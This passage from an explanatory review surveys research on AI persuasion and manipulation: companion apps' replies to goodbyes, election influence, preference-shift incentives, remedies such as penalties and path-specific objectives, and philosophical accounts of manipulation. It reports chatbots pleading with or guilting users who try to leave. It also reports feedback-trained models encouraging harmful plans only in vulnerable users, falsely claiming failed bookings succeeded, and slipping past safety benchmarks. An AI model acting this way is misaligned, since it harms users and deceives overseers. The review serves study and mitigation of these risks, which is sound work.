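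The instruction did not remove the effect completely, because a model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and omitting context. An operator who wants to mislead people can also leave the instruction out. A safeguard that the developer trains into the model is harder to remove. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and people who talked to it believed them 14 points less afterward. The other three companies' models, tested at the same time, mostly complied.

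When a second conversation rebutted the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. But the correction came immediately and from the same kind of source, which is rare outside an experiment.

### Goodbyes on companion apps

A companion app offers friendship or romance with an artificial character, and its operator often earns more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how these apps respond when a user tries to end a conversation. On each of six popular apps, they ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye.

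On five of the six apps, 37.4% of replies to users' goodbyes used an emotional tactic to delay the user. The rates were 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is designed for wellbeing and had no such replies. The average across all six apps is 31%, but the paper's summary gives 37% for all 1,200 goodbyes.

The researchers then tried five of the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and sent a farewell. Another 1,137 people read the same replies and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

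| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that the companion has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user has not answered | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
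| Plea that the companion needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

Appeals to the fear of missing out kept people in the conversation longest, and those people stayed out of curiosity. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect of any tactic, even those that seem designed to cause guilt. Many people replied out of politeness, and some out of anger.

De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase as up to 14 times. The average message counts give a ratio of nearly 16, but the starting point was very low, and people stayed less than a minute and a half longer. Some of the extra messages were further attempts to leave. In a sample of conversations that continued after the farewell, 75% of people said again that they were going.

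The second row of the table is worrying because the most effective tactic did not make people more inclined to quit the app. An operator who watches only usage and cancellations would therefore see no reason to stop using it. The audit does not show that any company chose these replies. Users create many of the characters on these apps, and a model can learn clingy replies to goodbyes from the human writing it was trained on. The audit found none of these tactics in Flourish, which shows that a companion app does not have to use them.

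### The gap between the laboratory and the world

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for AI's influence on voters in the American midterms of November 2026 and found no sign of it. Such influence should be visible in elections if AI models can out-argue champions. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign that sent chatbot text messages got a reply from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more.

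The reply rate is the strongest part of this evidence. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 1,700 reply. Even if the chatbot changed the votes of a remarkable one in ten of them, the campaign would gain 170 votes. The comparison with the polls is much weaker evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and advertisements differ from conversations.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli adds that trust matters too, since people in experiments treat the assistant as a reliable source by default, and that their willingness to take part suggests they do not hold their views very strongly. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that 14 minutes of sustained discussion would be hard to get outside a paid survey.

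*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that present systems fall somewhere between the typical person and the typical professional in overall persuasive skill. That estimate covers more skills than the experiments tested, including building relationships and moving crowds, so it does not contradict their results. Linch notes that the donations were fractions of a pound, but also cites a covert experiment on Reddit in which AI accounts changed more minds than nearly all human users did.

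*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated by simulation that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is modest, and traditional methods were much easier to expand.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

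### Assistants that already have people's attention

These arguments apply well to a stranger who has to interrupt people, but much less to the operator of an assistant that people open every day for help.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so random choices would land on a sponsored book about 20% of the time. When a search page listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one. When a chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, the figure rose to 61.2%.

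Of the people the chatbot tried to persuade, 22.3% reported noticing bias. When it was told to hide its intent, fewer people chose a sponsored book (40.7%) and fewer noticed bias (14.6%). People who used the chatbot were about as likely to keep their book rather than take a dollar as those who used the search page, so most seem to have been content with a choice that someone else had made for them.

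This study also paid its participants, but many people already ask assistants what to buy without being paid. The chatbot's users had come for advice and had little reason to resist it, so the chatbot did not have to win an argument. But choosing a book is a low-stakes decision, and steering someone toward one novel over another is far easier than changing their vote.

The effect of daily use on trust is less clear. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade people to choose right or wrong answers in a quiz. Its influence declined over repeated interactions, while human persuaders' influence did not. Daily users may therefore learn to discount an assistant.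 But an operator that talks to someone every day can renew an effect before it fades. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect.

Warnings may help people resist persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short warning before a conversation cut the persuasive effect by about 46%. But in the bookshop, a warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced the rate at which people chose sponsored books only from 61.2% to 55.5%, and the change was not significant. Perhaps people saw no harm in a sponsored book that sounded good, whereas a warning about political persuasion gave them a reason to doubt the argument itself.

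Competing messages are the remaining protection, and a daily assistant can weaken that too if its users talk to fewer people and so hear fewer objections to what it tells them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. The study cannot show that the app caused either, and most of the original group did not answer the second survey.

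Both sides in an election can use the same persuasive model, which should cancel out some of its influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this effect is limited because the company that supplies the model can decide which positions it can be used to argue for.

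## What the system is rewarded for when people's preferences can change

An assistant that someone uses every day can change what they want as well as what they do, but most training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. Carroll and colleagues open their 2024 paper with an example. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget all that and order fast food. If the developer trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling satisfied, an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

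### One person, several reward functions

The 2024 model gives a person a separate reward function for each state of mind. It has five parts:

- $S$, the possible states of the outside world;
- $\Theta$, the person's possible cognitive states, where a cognitive state $\theta$ covers any preferences, beliefs or emotions that affect how the person judges events;
- $A$, the actions open to the system;
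- $T$, a rule giving the probability of each next state of the world and of the person after an action;
- $R_\theta$, the reward function the person has in cognitive state $\theta$.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each event one score, but when preferences can change, each event has a score for every cognitive state, including states the person is not in at the time. People do judge events this way. For example, someone sober can have firm views about what friends should let them do when drunk.

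The baseline is a do-nothing policy, under which the person's reward function changes only as it would without the system. A policy influences the person if their reward function is likely to change differently under that policy than under the baseline. An objective creates an incentive to influence the person if every policy that scores best on that objective influences them.

The paper's main example is Bob, who has two possible cognitive states. In his natural state, he wants to avoid conspiracy theories. In his influenced state, he believes them and wants more. At each step, the system either pushes conspiracy content, which puts Bob in his influenced state for the next step, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state.

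| Action | Natural Bob's score | Influenced Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| Push conspiracy content | −100 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, much as a feed adds up clicks. Natural Bob scores the first push −100, and influenced Bob scores every later push +100. Over $H$ steps, constant pushing earns $-100 + 100(H-1)$ and doing nothing earns $10H$.

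| Horizon (steps) | Always push | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Pushing earns the system more total reward than not pushing when the horizon is at least three steps. The first push puts the system 110 points behind and each later one gains 90, so two later pushes more than make up the loss. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the first state after being influenced. If the system earns a higher average reward in the long run from the influenced person, then influencing them earns more total reward over a long enough horizon.

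The arithmetic treats 100 points from influenced Bob as equal to 100 points from uninfluenced Bob. If influenced Bob's scores were a tenth as large, the system would never get a higher total by influencing him. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether anyone can compare scores this way across versions of a person, but a system that adds up clicks makes the comparison automatically.

### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

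Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the person scores each step.

| Objective | Whose judgement it uses | What it encourages with Bob | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Pushing, from a horizon of three steps | Favours turning people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Pushing, even with a one-step horizon | Ignores every earlier objection |
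| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Leaving a natural Bob alone, but keeping an influenced Bob influenced | Locks in whatever the person wanted first |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been by then under the do-nothing policy | Leaving him alone | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and can still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, with a ban on altering how their preferences develop | Leaving him alone | Often rules out almost everything except inaction |
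| Myopic reward | The person at that step, with a one-step horizon | Leaving a natural Bob alone, but pushing an influenced one | Misses delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | Whatever that version wants | Requires someone to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each with a veto | Leaving him alone | Often permits only inaction |

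People often judge an experience better afterwards, which is a reason to use final reward, but final reward can also favour changing their judgement. After a single push, influenced Bob looks back and scores it +100, while natural Bob would have scored doing nothing only +10. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance between final reward and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a chatbot's replies after reading them and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A flattering reply can win the comparison by changing the reader's judgement.

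Initial reward can still give an assistant a motive to influence people, even though their later preferences do not count. The paper's example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will motivate him to write. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and scores it −10 at every step, but the assistant keeps him writing because only his initial preferences count. Natural shifts reward has the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone.

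Real-time reward can favour actions that no version of the person wants. Suppose the original person scores doing nothing at 5 and pushing at 0, while the influenced person scores them at 25 and 20. Both versions consider every push 5 points worse than doing nothing. Yet over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, while nine pushes and one final step of doing nothing earn 185, because the influenced person scores both actions higher.

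### Why changing the horizon does not solve the problem

A short horizon would protect Bob, since pushing conspiracy theories on him loses points over one or two steps, but it would reward clickbait. The misleading headline described earlier, which gained three clicks at once and then lost one a day, produces a net gain at horizons of one to three days, breaks even at four and loses after that. If each of Bob's steps also lasts a day, no horizon is safe for a platform where both strategies are possible, because pushing conspiracy theories gains points at horizons of three days or more.

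Carroll and colleagues identify two effects of a longer horizon besides exposing delayed harm. It makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps, and it gives influence more time to make up for any reward lost at first. These effects can oppose each other, and the paper includes a contrived case in which influence increases reward at every odd horizon and never at an even one.

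It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises. A video recommender might choose one video at a time, picking each to maximise the predicted watch time for the whole session. That prediction already accounts for what the viewer will do next. If the operator keeps retraining the recommender on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session. A company could therefore call its recommender short-sighted and still get long-horizon behaviour.

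### Giving every version of the person a veto

The eighth objective, ParetoUD, allows influence only when all versions of the person accept it. The letters UD stand for "unambiguous desirability", which requires:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total score that the person in state $\theta$ would expect to give policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the do-nothing policy. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that cannot be improved for one version of the person without becoming worse for another.

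The rule works well for Taylor, who is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Stuck Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. The rule also avoids comparing scores between versions of a person, because it compares each version's score for a policy only with that version's score for inaction.

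In Bob's case, the rule doesn't allow the system to push at all, because even one push leaves natural Bob 110 points worse off than inaction would, so he vetoes it. Every version of Bob that the system could create also has a veto, including versions nobody would trust to judge. The more versions there are, the harder it is to satisfy them all. If ten versions each had an independent 90% chance of accepting a policy, there would be only a 35% chance that all ten accepted it.

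Doing nothing always passes the test, which makes the rule safe in one sense. But a person in a bad situation stays there whenever one possible version of them would object to the way out.

### Chatbots that learn from a thumbs-up

Bob and Derek are thought experiments. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a language model would find such strategies by itself (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. After each round, training made replies with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely, and the next round began with the updated model.

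The researchers chose four settings where they expected trouble:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for harmful plans, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for giving it. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed but users could not see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip.
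- In advice conversations, users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model. Limiting conversations to one or two steps did not prevent it. When the team tried up to ten steps, training was too unstable to show whether longer planning makes the problem worse.

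In another test of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while everyone else's suggested independence. The model learned to encourage the 2% in harmful plans and to give the rest appropriate advice. This is the most worrying result, because a model that behaves well with 98% of users will look safe in most checks. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

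Public tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language often showed little or no change even when every user rewarded harm. When only 2% of users did, the scores matched those of the original model.

The obvious remedies helped only partly. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations but improved the model's test scores. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying about completed bookings, but the model then steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

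The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment shows the effect of training on such feedback but doesn't measure how many real people would give it. They concede that the advice setting in particular is unrealistic. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead real people who rated their answers to factual and coding questions.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the mildest form of the problem mathematically. Training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring replies. Suppose a model agrees with users' mistakes in 20% of its replies before training, but in 40% of its highest-scoring ones. Training that favours high scores will push the overall rate above 20%, even if nobody set out to reward agreement. The paper proposes choosing the policy closest to the one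 ordinary training would produce, among those no more sycophantic than the original model. This would prevent an increase but would not reduce the original 20%.

The 2% result is also relevant to a dispute about personalisation. In ordinary RLHF, the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate a reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that averaging everyone's preferences serves hardly anyone well, and that developers can manage the risks of manipulation and locked-in values with fixed safety limits. Williams and colleagues' filters were similar limits, and they worked unevenly.

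### Penalties for changing people's tastes

A developer can try to put a price on influence. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained simulated recommenders to maximise:

$$V_{\text{current}} + \nu_1 V_{\text{original}} + \nu_2 V_{\text{random}}$$

Each $V$ is the expected engagement with the same recommended items, judged by a different set of tastes. $V_{\text{current}}$ uses the person's tastes at that moment, which the recommender may have shaped. $V_{\text{original}}$ uses the tastes they started with. $V_{\text{random}}$ uses the tastes they would have developed with a feed of random items, a stand-in for having no recommender. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the original and random-feed tastes matter. A recommender that changes someone's tastes and then caters to the new ones scores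 high on $V_{\text{current}}$ and low on the other two.

Giving weight to a person's original tastes changes the system's choice only if the weight is large enough. In the earlier example of a feed that chose between cooking and politics, six rounds of politics earned 3.8 expected clicks and six rounds of cooking earned 3.0. Judged by the person's original tastes, politics would have earned only 6 × 0.4 = 2.4, and cooking would still have earned 3.0. If the original tastes count as much as the current ones, politics wins by 6.2 to 6.0. Cooking wins only if the original tastes count more than 1.33 times as much as the current ones.

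In the 2022 simulation, all three terms had equal weight, and the penalty changed the results a great deal:

| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes | Score by random-feed tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
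| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by shifting people's tastes toward content their original selves would not have enjoyed. The penalty fixed this, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% loss that the researchers call slight. Compared with the one-step recommender without a penalty, the loss is about 8%, which a company might accept more readily. The penalised recommenders' higher totals are weak evidence of success, because those recommenders were trained to maximise that total.

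A real platform cannot see people's tastes and would have to infer them from their choices. When the team did this with simulated users, the penalised recommender still scored well above the unpenalised one, at 15.52 to 3.36. But when judged by the inferred tastes, the unpenalised recommender scored 7.17, more than twice its true score. The method therefore ranked the two correctly but badly understated the harm. The team also designed the simulation so that influencing people would be rewarded, and real users may change in more complicated ways.

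The penalty applies to good and bad changes in preferences alike. If a recommender helps someone discover a love of jazz, the formula penalizes it because the person's tastes now differ from both their original tastes and those they would have developed with a random feed.

### Removing the reward for one route of influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more selective method. The designer picks out a "delicate" part of the situation, which is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. The system then chooses the action $a$ that maximises:

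$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\right]$$

Here $U$ is the total reward, $Z$ is the delicate part, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is how that part would have turned out if the system had taken a default action $\bar a$. The system gets credit for everything its action achieves except what it achieves by changing $Z$.

The paper illustrates this with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate, the calculation assumes the person is still on the path whatever the robot does. Pushing then gains nothing, so the robot takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way, because the calculation starts from where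 the person actually is.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on simulated recommenders, treating users' preferences as delicate but leaving the recommenders free to win users' loyalty. Preferences still drifted, but more slowly, while accuracy was about the same and training took less than 15% longer. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. Accurate recommendations changed them faster because they showed the same topics often.

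The method removes the reward for changing preferences, but preferences can still change as a side effect. It is safe only if accidental influence rarely does harm, a condition called stability that is, by the paper's own account, hard to prove. Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite this simulation as a reason to count side effects in their definition of an incentive. They also put path-specific objectives and the 2022 penalty in the same category as the natural shifts reward, so Derek's unhappy career as a poet is a problem for both.

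$Z_{\bar a}$ is also hard to calculate. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot separate the effect through one route from the effect through the others, so the designer has to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

### When influence is the purpose

These remedies suit a system that should leave people's preferences alone, but work much less well for a tutor, therapy chatbot or health coach, because such a system has no reason to act without an incentive to change people.

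The 2024 paper makes the point with a second example, in which every number and transition matches Bob's case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which she scores −100 while tired and +100 once energised, or leave her alone, which she scores +10 while tired and −100 once energised. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the feed to leave Bob alone, but any rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases the same way, so the designer has to specify what distinguishes them.

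In a hypothetical example, Maya walks 3,000 steps a day and signs up for an AI exercise coach because she wants to reach 6,000. The coach can send her no messages, help her plan walks, or shame her for sitting down. Shaming works mainly by making her anxious about her health.

| Coach's approach | Steps per day | Steps per day if her anxiety did not change |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 3,000 | 3,000 |
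| Planned walks and reminders | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| Shaming messages | 7,000 | 3,400 |

If the operator rewards only steps, the coach learns to shame Maya. If the operator heavily penalises any change from what she would have done without the app, the coach sends nothing. A path-specific objective that treats anxiety as delicate uses the last column, so the coach plans walks. This objective works because the designer decided in advance that Maya's walking habits were open to change and her anxiety was not. *Constructive Alignment* sorts preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, which gives designers terms for such decisions. The designer might let the coach try to change Maya's wish to stay on the couch but not how she sees herself.

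The designer also has to limit the methods the system can use. Reminders could make Maya anxious too, even if the system is no longer rewarded for her anxiety. Banning shaming, allowing at most two reminders a day and regularly checking her anxiety would address some of what the objective leaves out.

Capping the coach's reward at 6,000 steps removes its reason to push Maya toward 15,000. The other limits are still needed, because shaming her would still earn 6,000 points, while planned walks would earn 5,500.

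After three months, Maya may tell the app that her goal has changed and she now wants to walk 10,000 steps. She may have discovered that she loves walking, or the coach may have talked her into it. Asking her may not reveal which. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that the wording of a question can shape the preference people report. So before the coach starts work, the designer has to write a rule for when a new goal counts as Maya's own.

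## Telling manipulation from acceptable influence

If Maya's exercise coach truthfully told her that longer walks would probably help her sleep, and she then decided to walk 10,000 steps a day, most people would call the new goal her own. Fewer would say so if the coach had persuaded her by making her ashamed of her body. Both methods change what she wants, and philosophers disagree about what makes one of them manipulative.

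The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the debate, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised 2026), separates the question of which kinds of influence count as manipulation from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. People often confuse the two.

### Four accounts and their hard cases

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Patients, for instance, seem to agree to surgery more often when they hear that 90% of people survive it than when they hear that 10% die, although the two figures mean the same thing. A surgeon who picks the wording to get a yes is relying on framing, an effect the patient doesn't notice. AI researchers still use this idea. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests a display that warns people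 about a chatbot's tactics, defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward a hidden objective.

Manipulation isn't always hidden. A teenager who nags a parent forty times for a new phone hides nothing, and a parent who gives in knows exactly what happened. Guilt trips and peer pressure are often just as open. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. That fits a salesman who poses as a neutral adviser, but the teenager's intention is no secret either. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation, which seems about right.

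Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy, is the classic case. The account also covers manipulation without lies. Carroll and colleagues (2023) give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about recent crashes. Every statement is true, but the listener may become more frightened than the risk warrants.

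Emotional blackmail is hard to explain on this account. If a man says he will sulk for a week unless his friend comes to his party, and he really will, the friend has no false belief and good reason to dread the sulking. Noggle replied in 2025 that such pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. His reply fits a parent who buys the phone for some peace while still thinking it a bad idea. It fits less well if the friend calmly decides that one dull party is better than a week of sulking.

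Noggle's critics and allies also disagree about whose standards determine whether influence is manipulative. If a sincere campaigner frightens parents about a safe vaccine, she is manipulating them by an objective standard but not by her own, because she thinks the fear is appropriate. The influencer's own standards are hard to apply when the influencer is software, which may have no opinion about what people ought to fear.

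Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King placed manipulation between persuasion and coercion, as pressure that a person can resist, but only with difficulty. In their example, a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that he needs it but takes it because refusing would be awkward. The pressure account explains the sulking friend and the nagging teenager well. It does not cover Iago, who mostly works by deceit, but most of its supporters claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. It can also include too much. A woman who honestly tells her brother that she will stop lending him money if he keeps gambling is pressuring him, but few people would call her manipulative. To exclude such cases, Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that pressure should count as manipulation only when it targets a weakness that leaves the person unable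 to resist.

In a 2022 paper, Klenk looks at the influencer's attitude instead. He argues that manipulators influence people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons to do what the manipulator wants. This account suits software particularly well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content, layouts and notifications and keeps whichever raise purchases or votes. The winning notification may work by misleading people, which nobody intended or checked for.

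Dressing up for a job interview seems to be a problem for Klenk's carelessness account. An applicant wears a good suit for the impression it makes, and it reveals very little about what they are like from day to day. The encyclopedia uses the same case against theories that treat all non-rational influence as manipulation.

Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure would cover most of these examples, but it wouldn't explain what they have in common. Shlomo Cohen argues that the examples need not share any single feature, and that clear cases of manipulation shade into innocent influence.

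### Whether a machine can intend to manipulate

Many definitions of manipulation require some intention, but how much is unclear even for people. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want one's own way and be reckless about how one gets it. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and Joan's behaviour looks manipulative even though she never consciously meant to have that effect. A trained system may have no intentions in the human sense, so a definition that requires them could fail to count its behaviour as manipulation, whatever its effect on people.

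Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems along four dimensions:

- Incentive: the system gets more reward in training if it changes people's behaviour, beliefs, preferences or feelings.
- Intent: the system behaves as if it were planning how its actions will serve some objective.
- Covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the influence leaves people worse off.

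They do not combine these into one definition, because each dimension has its own problems. For example, a recommender in training might show a viewer a random video that happens to frighten them into watching more. The effect is covert, harmful and rewarded, but the system produced it by accident. This would count as manipulation under a definition that ignored intent.

Carroll's team proposes looking for a systematic pattern in what the system does, without claiming that it has a mind. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* takes the same approach. Carroll's team also reviews more exact tests. Under Henry Ashton's test, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. By this test, a feed that ranks posts by predicted clicks intends the clicks but not any political hostility that follows, because it has no measure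 of hostility to observe.

Another test, from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, is whether a system would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose a companion app answers 30% of goodbyes with a plea to stay, and its developer retrains it so that longer chats no longer earn more reward. If the rate falls to 2%, the pleas were probably a means of prolonging chats. If it stays at 30%, the model may just be copying how people say goodbye in novels.

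A consistent pattern of behaviour can therefore be used in place of intent to identify manipulation, but only if the behaviour changes with what the system gains. The strongest example so far comes from an experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which a chatbot encouraged harmful plans only in the 2% of users who rewarded it. Neither chance nor simple imitation would produce that pattern.

The app's users get the same plea whether the model planned it or copied it, which is a good reason to look at the developer's conduct as well as the machine's. The encyclopedia suggests extending Klenk's idea so that an algorithm counts as manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent it from manipulating people. A developer who never tested how a companion app handles goodbyes could then be at fault even if no one knows what the model intended.

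### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two ways manipulation can hurt people. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to think a decision through, and by their definition manipulation always causes it. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation works and the resulting change is bad for the person.

Honest persuasion can also end badly, so a bad result does not prove manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone persuaded by sound reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

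The harder question is whether a good result can excuse manipulation. Shaming messages got Maya past her target of 6,000 steps a day, while planned walks left her slightly short. Few if any philosophers think harm to the target is the only thing wrong with manipulation, a view on which shaming that improved her health would be unobjectionable. An absolute ban has no more support, because it would forbid an interrogator to manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

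A common middle position is that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an action but can be outweighed by something more important. The encyclopedia gives the example of Tonya, who has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away may be doing the right thing overall, though it would have been better to convince her honestly, if that was possible.

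This matters for Maya because her coach has an honest alternative. Shaming gains her 4,000 steps a day, but planned walks gain her 2,500, so only the remaining 1,500 count in favor of shaming. Those steps are a weak excuse for it, especially since it makes her anxious about her health. The operator is also badly placed to judge whether the benefit justifies the method, because it knows which method it is using but can only predict the result, and it usually decides for itself what counts as a good result.

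Cohen would not presume that the coach is doing something wrong. He argues that manipulation is not typically bad, because people constantly use non-rational influence to calm each other's insecurities and smooth over awkward moments. But his definition of manipulation is broad, and a person can accept those cases and still object to shaming.

Persuasion and manipulation often occur together. El-Sayed and colleagues note that a human fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and also shame a client's body. A reviewer who labels the whole session either "persuasion" or "manipulation" will miss part of what happened.

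### A health prompt with two possible purposes

The same message can also serve different purposes. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, imagine an AI agent that prompts someone to stand up. In one version, it does so because the person's vital signs suggest a health risk. In the other, the prompt is mainly meant to satisfy an insurer's rule about how customers behave. Jenkins and colleagues think the insurer's version may be exploitative manipulation.

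Standing up might do the wearer just as much good in both versions, so we can't tell them apart by whether she benefits, but we can by whether her belief about the prompt is true. If she thinks the prompt is a response to her vital signs, the insurer's version gives her a false belief, which counts against it on Noggle's account. She can see the prompt, so it is hidden influence only if hiding its purpose is enough to make it so. On Klenk's account, whether the prompt is manipulative depends on whether the insurer cares about giving her a good reason to stand.

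Suppose the prompt instead reads "Stand up now to keep your insurance discount." There is no longer a false belief or a hidden purpose, but the customer is under pressure not to lose the discount. That loss may be trivial for one customer and serious for another.

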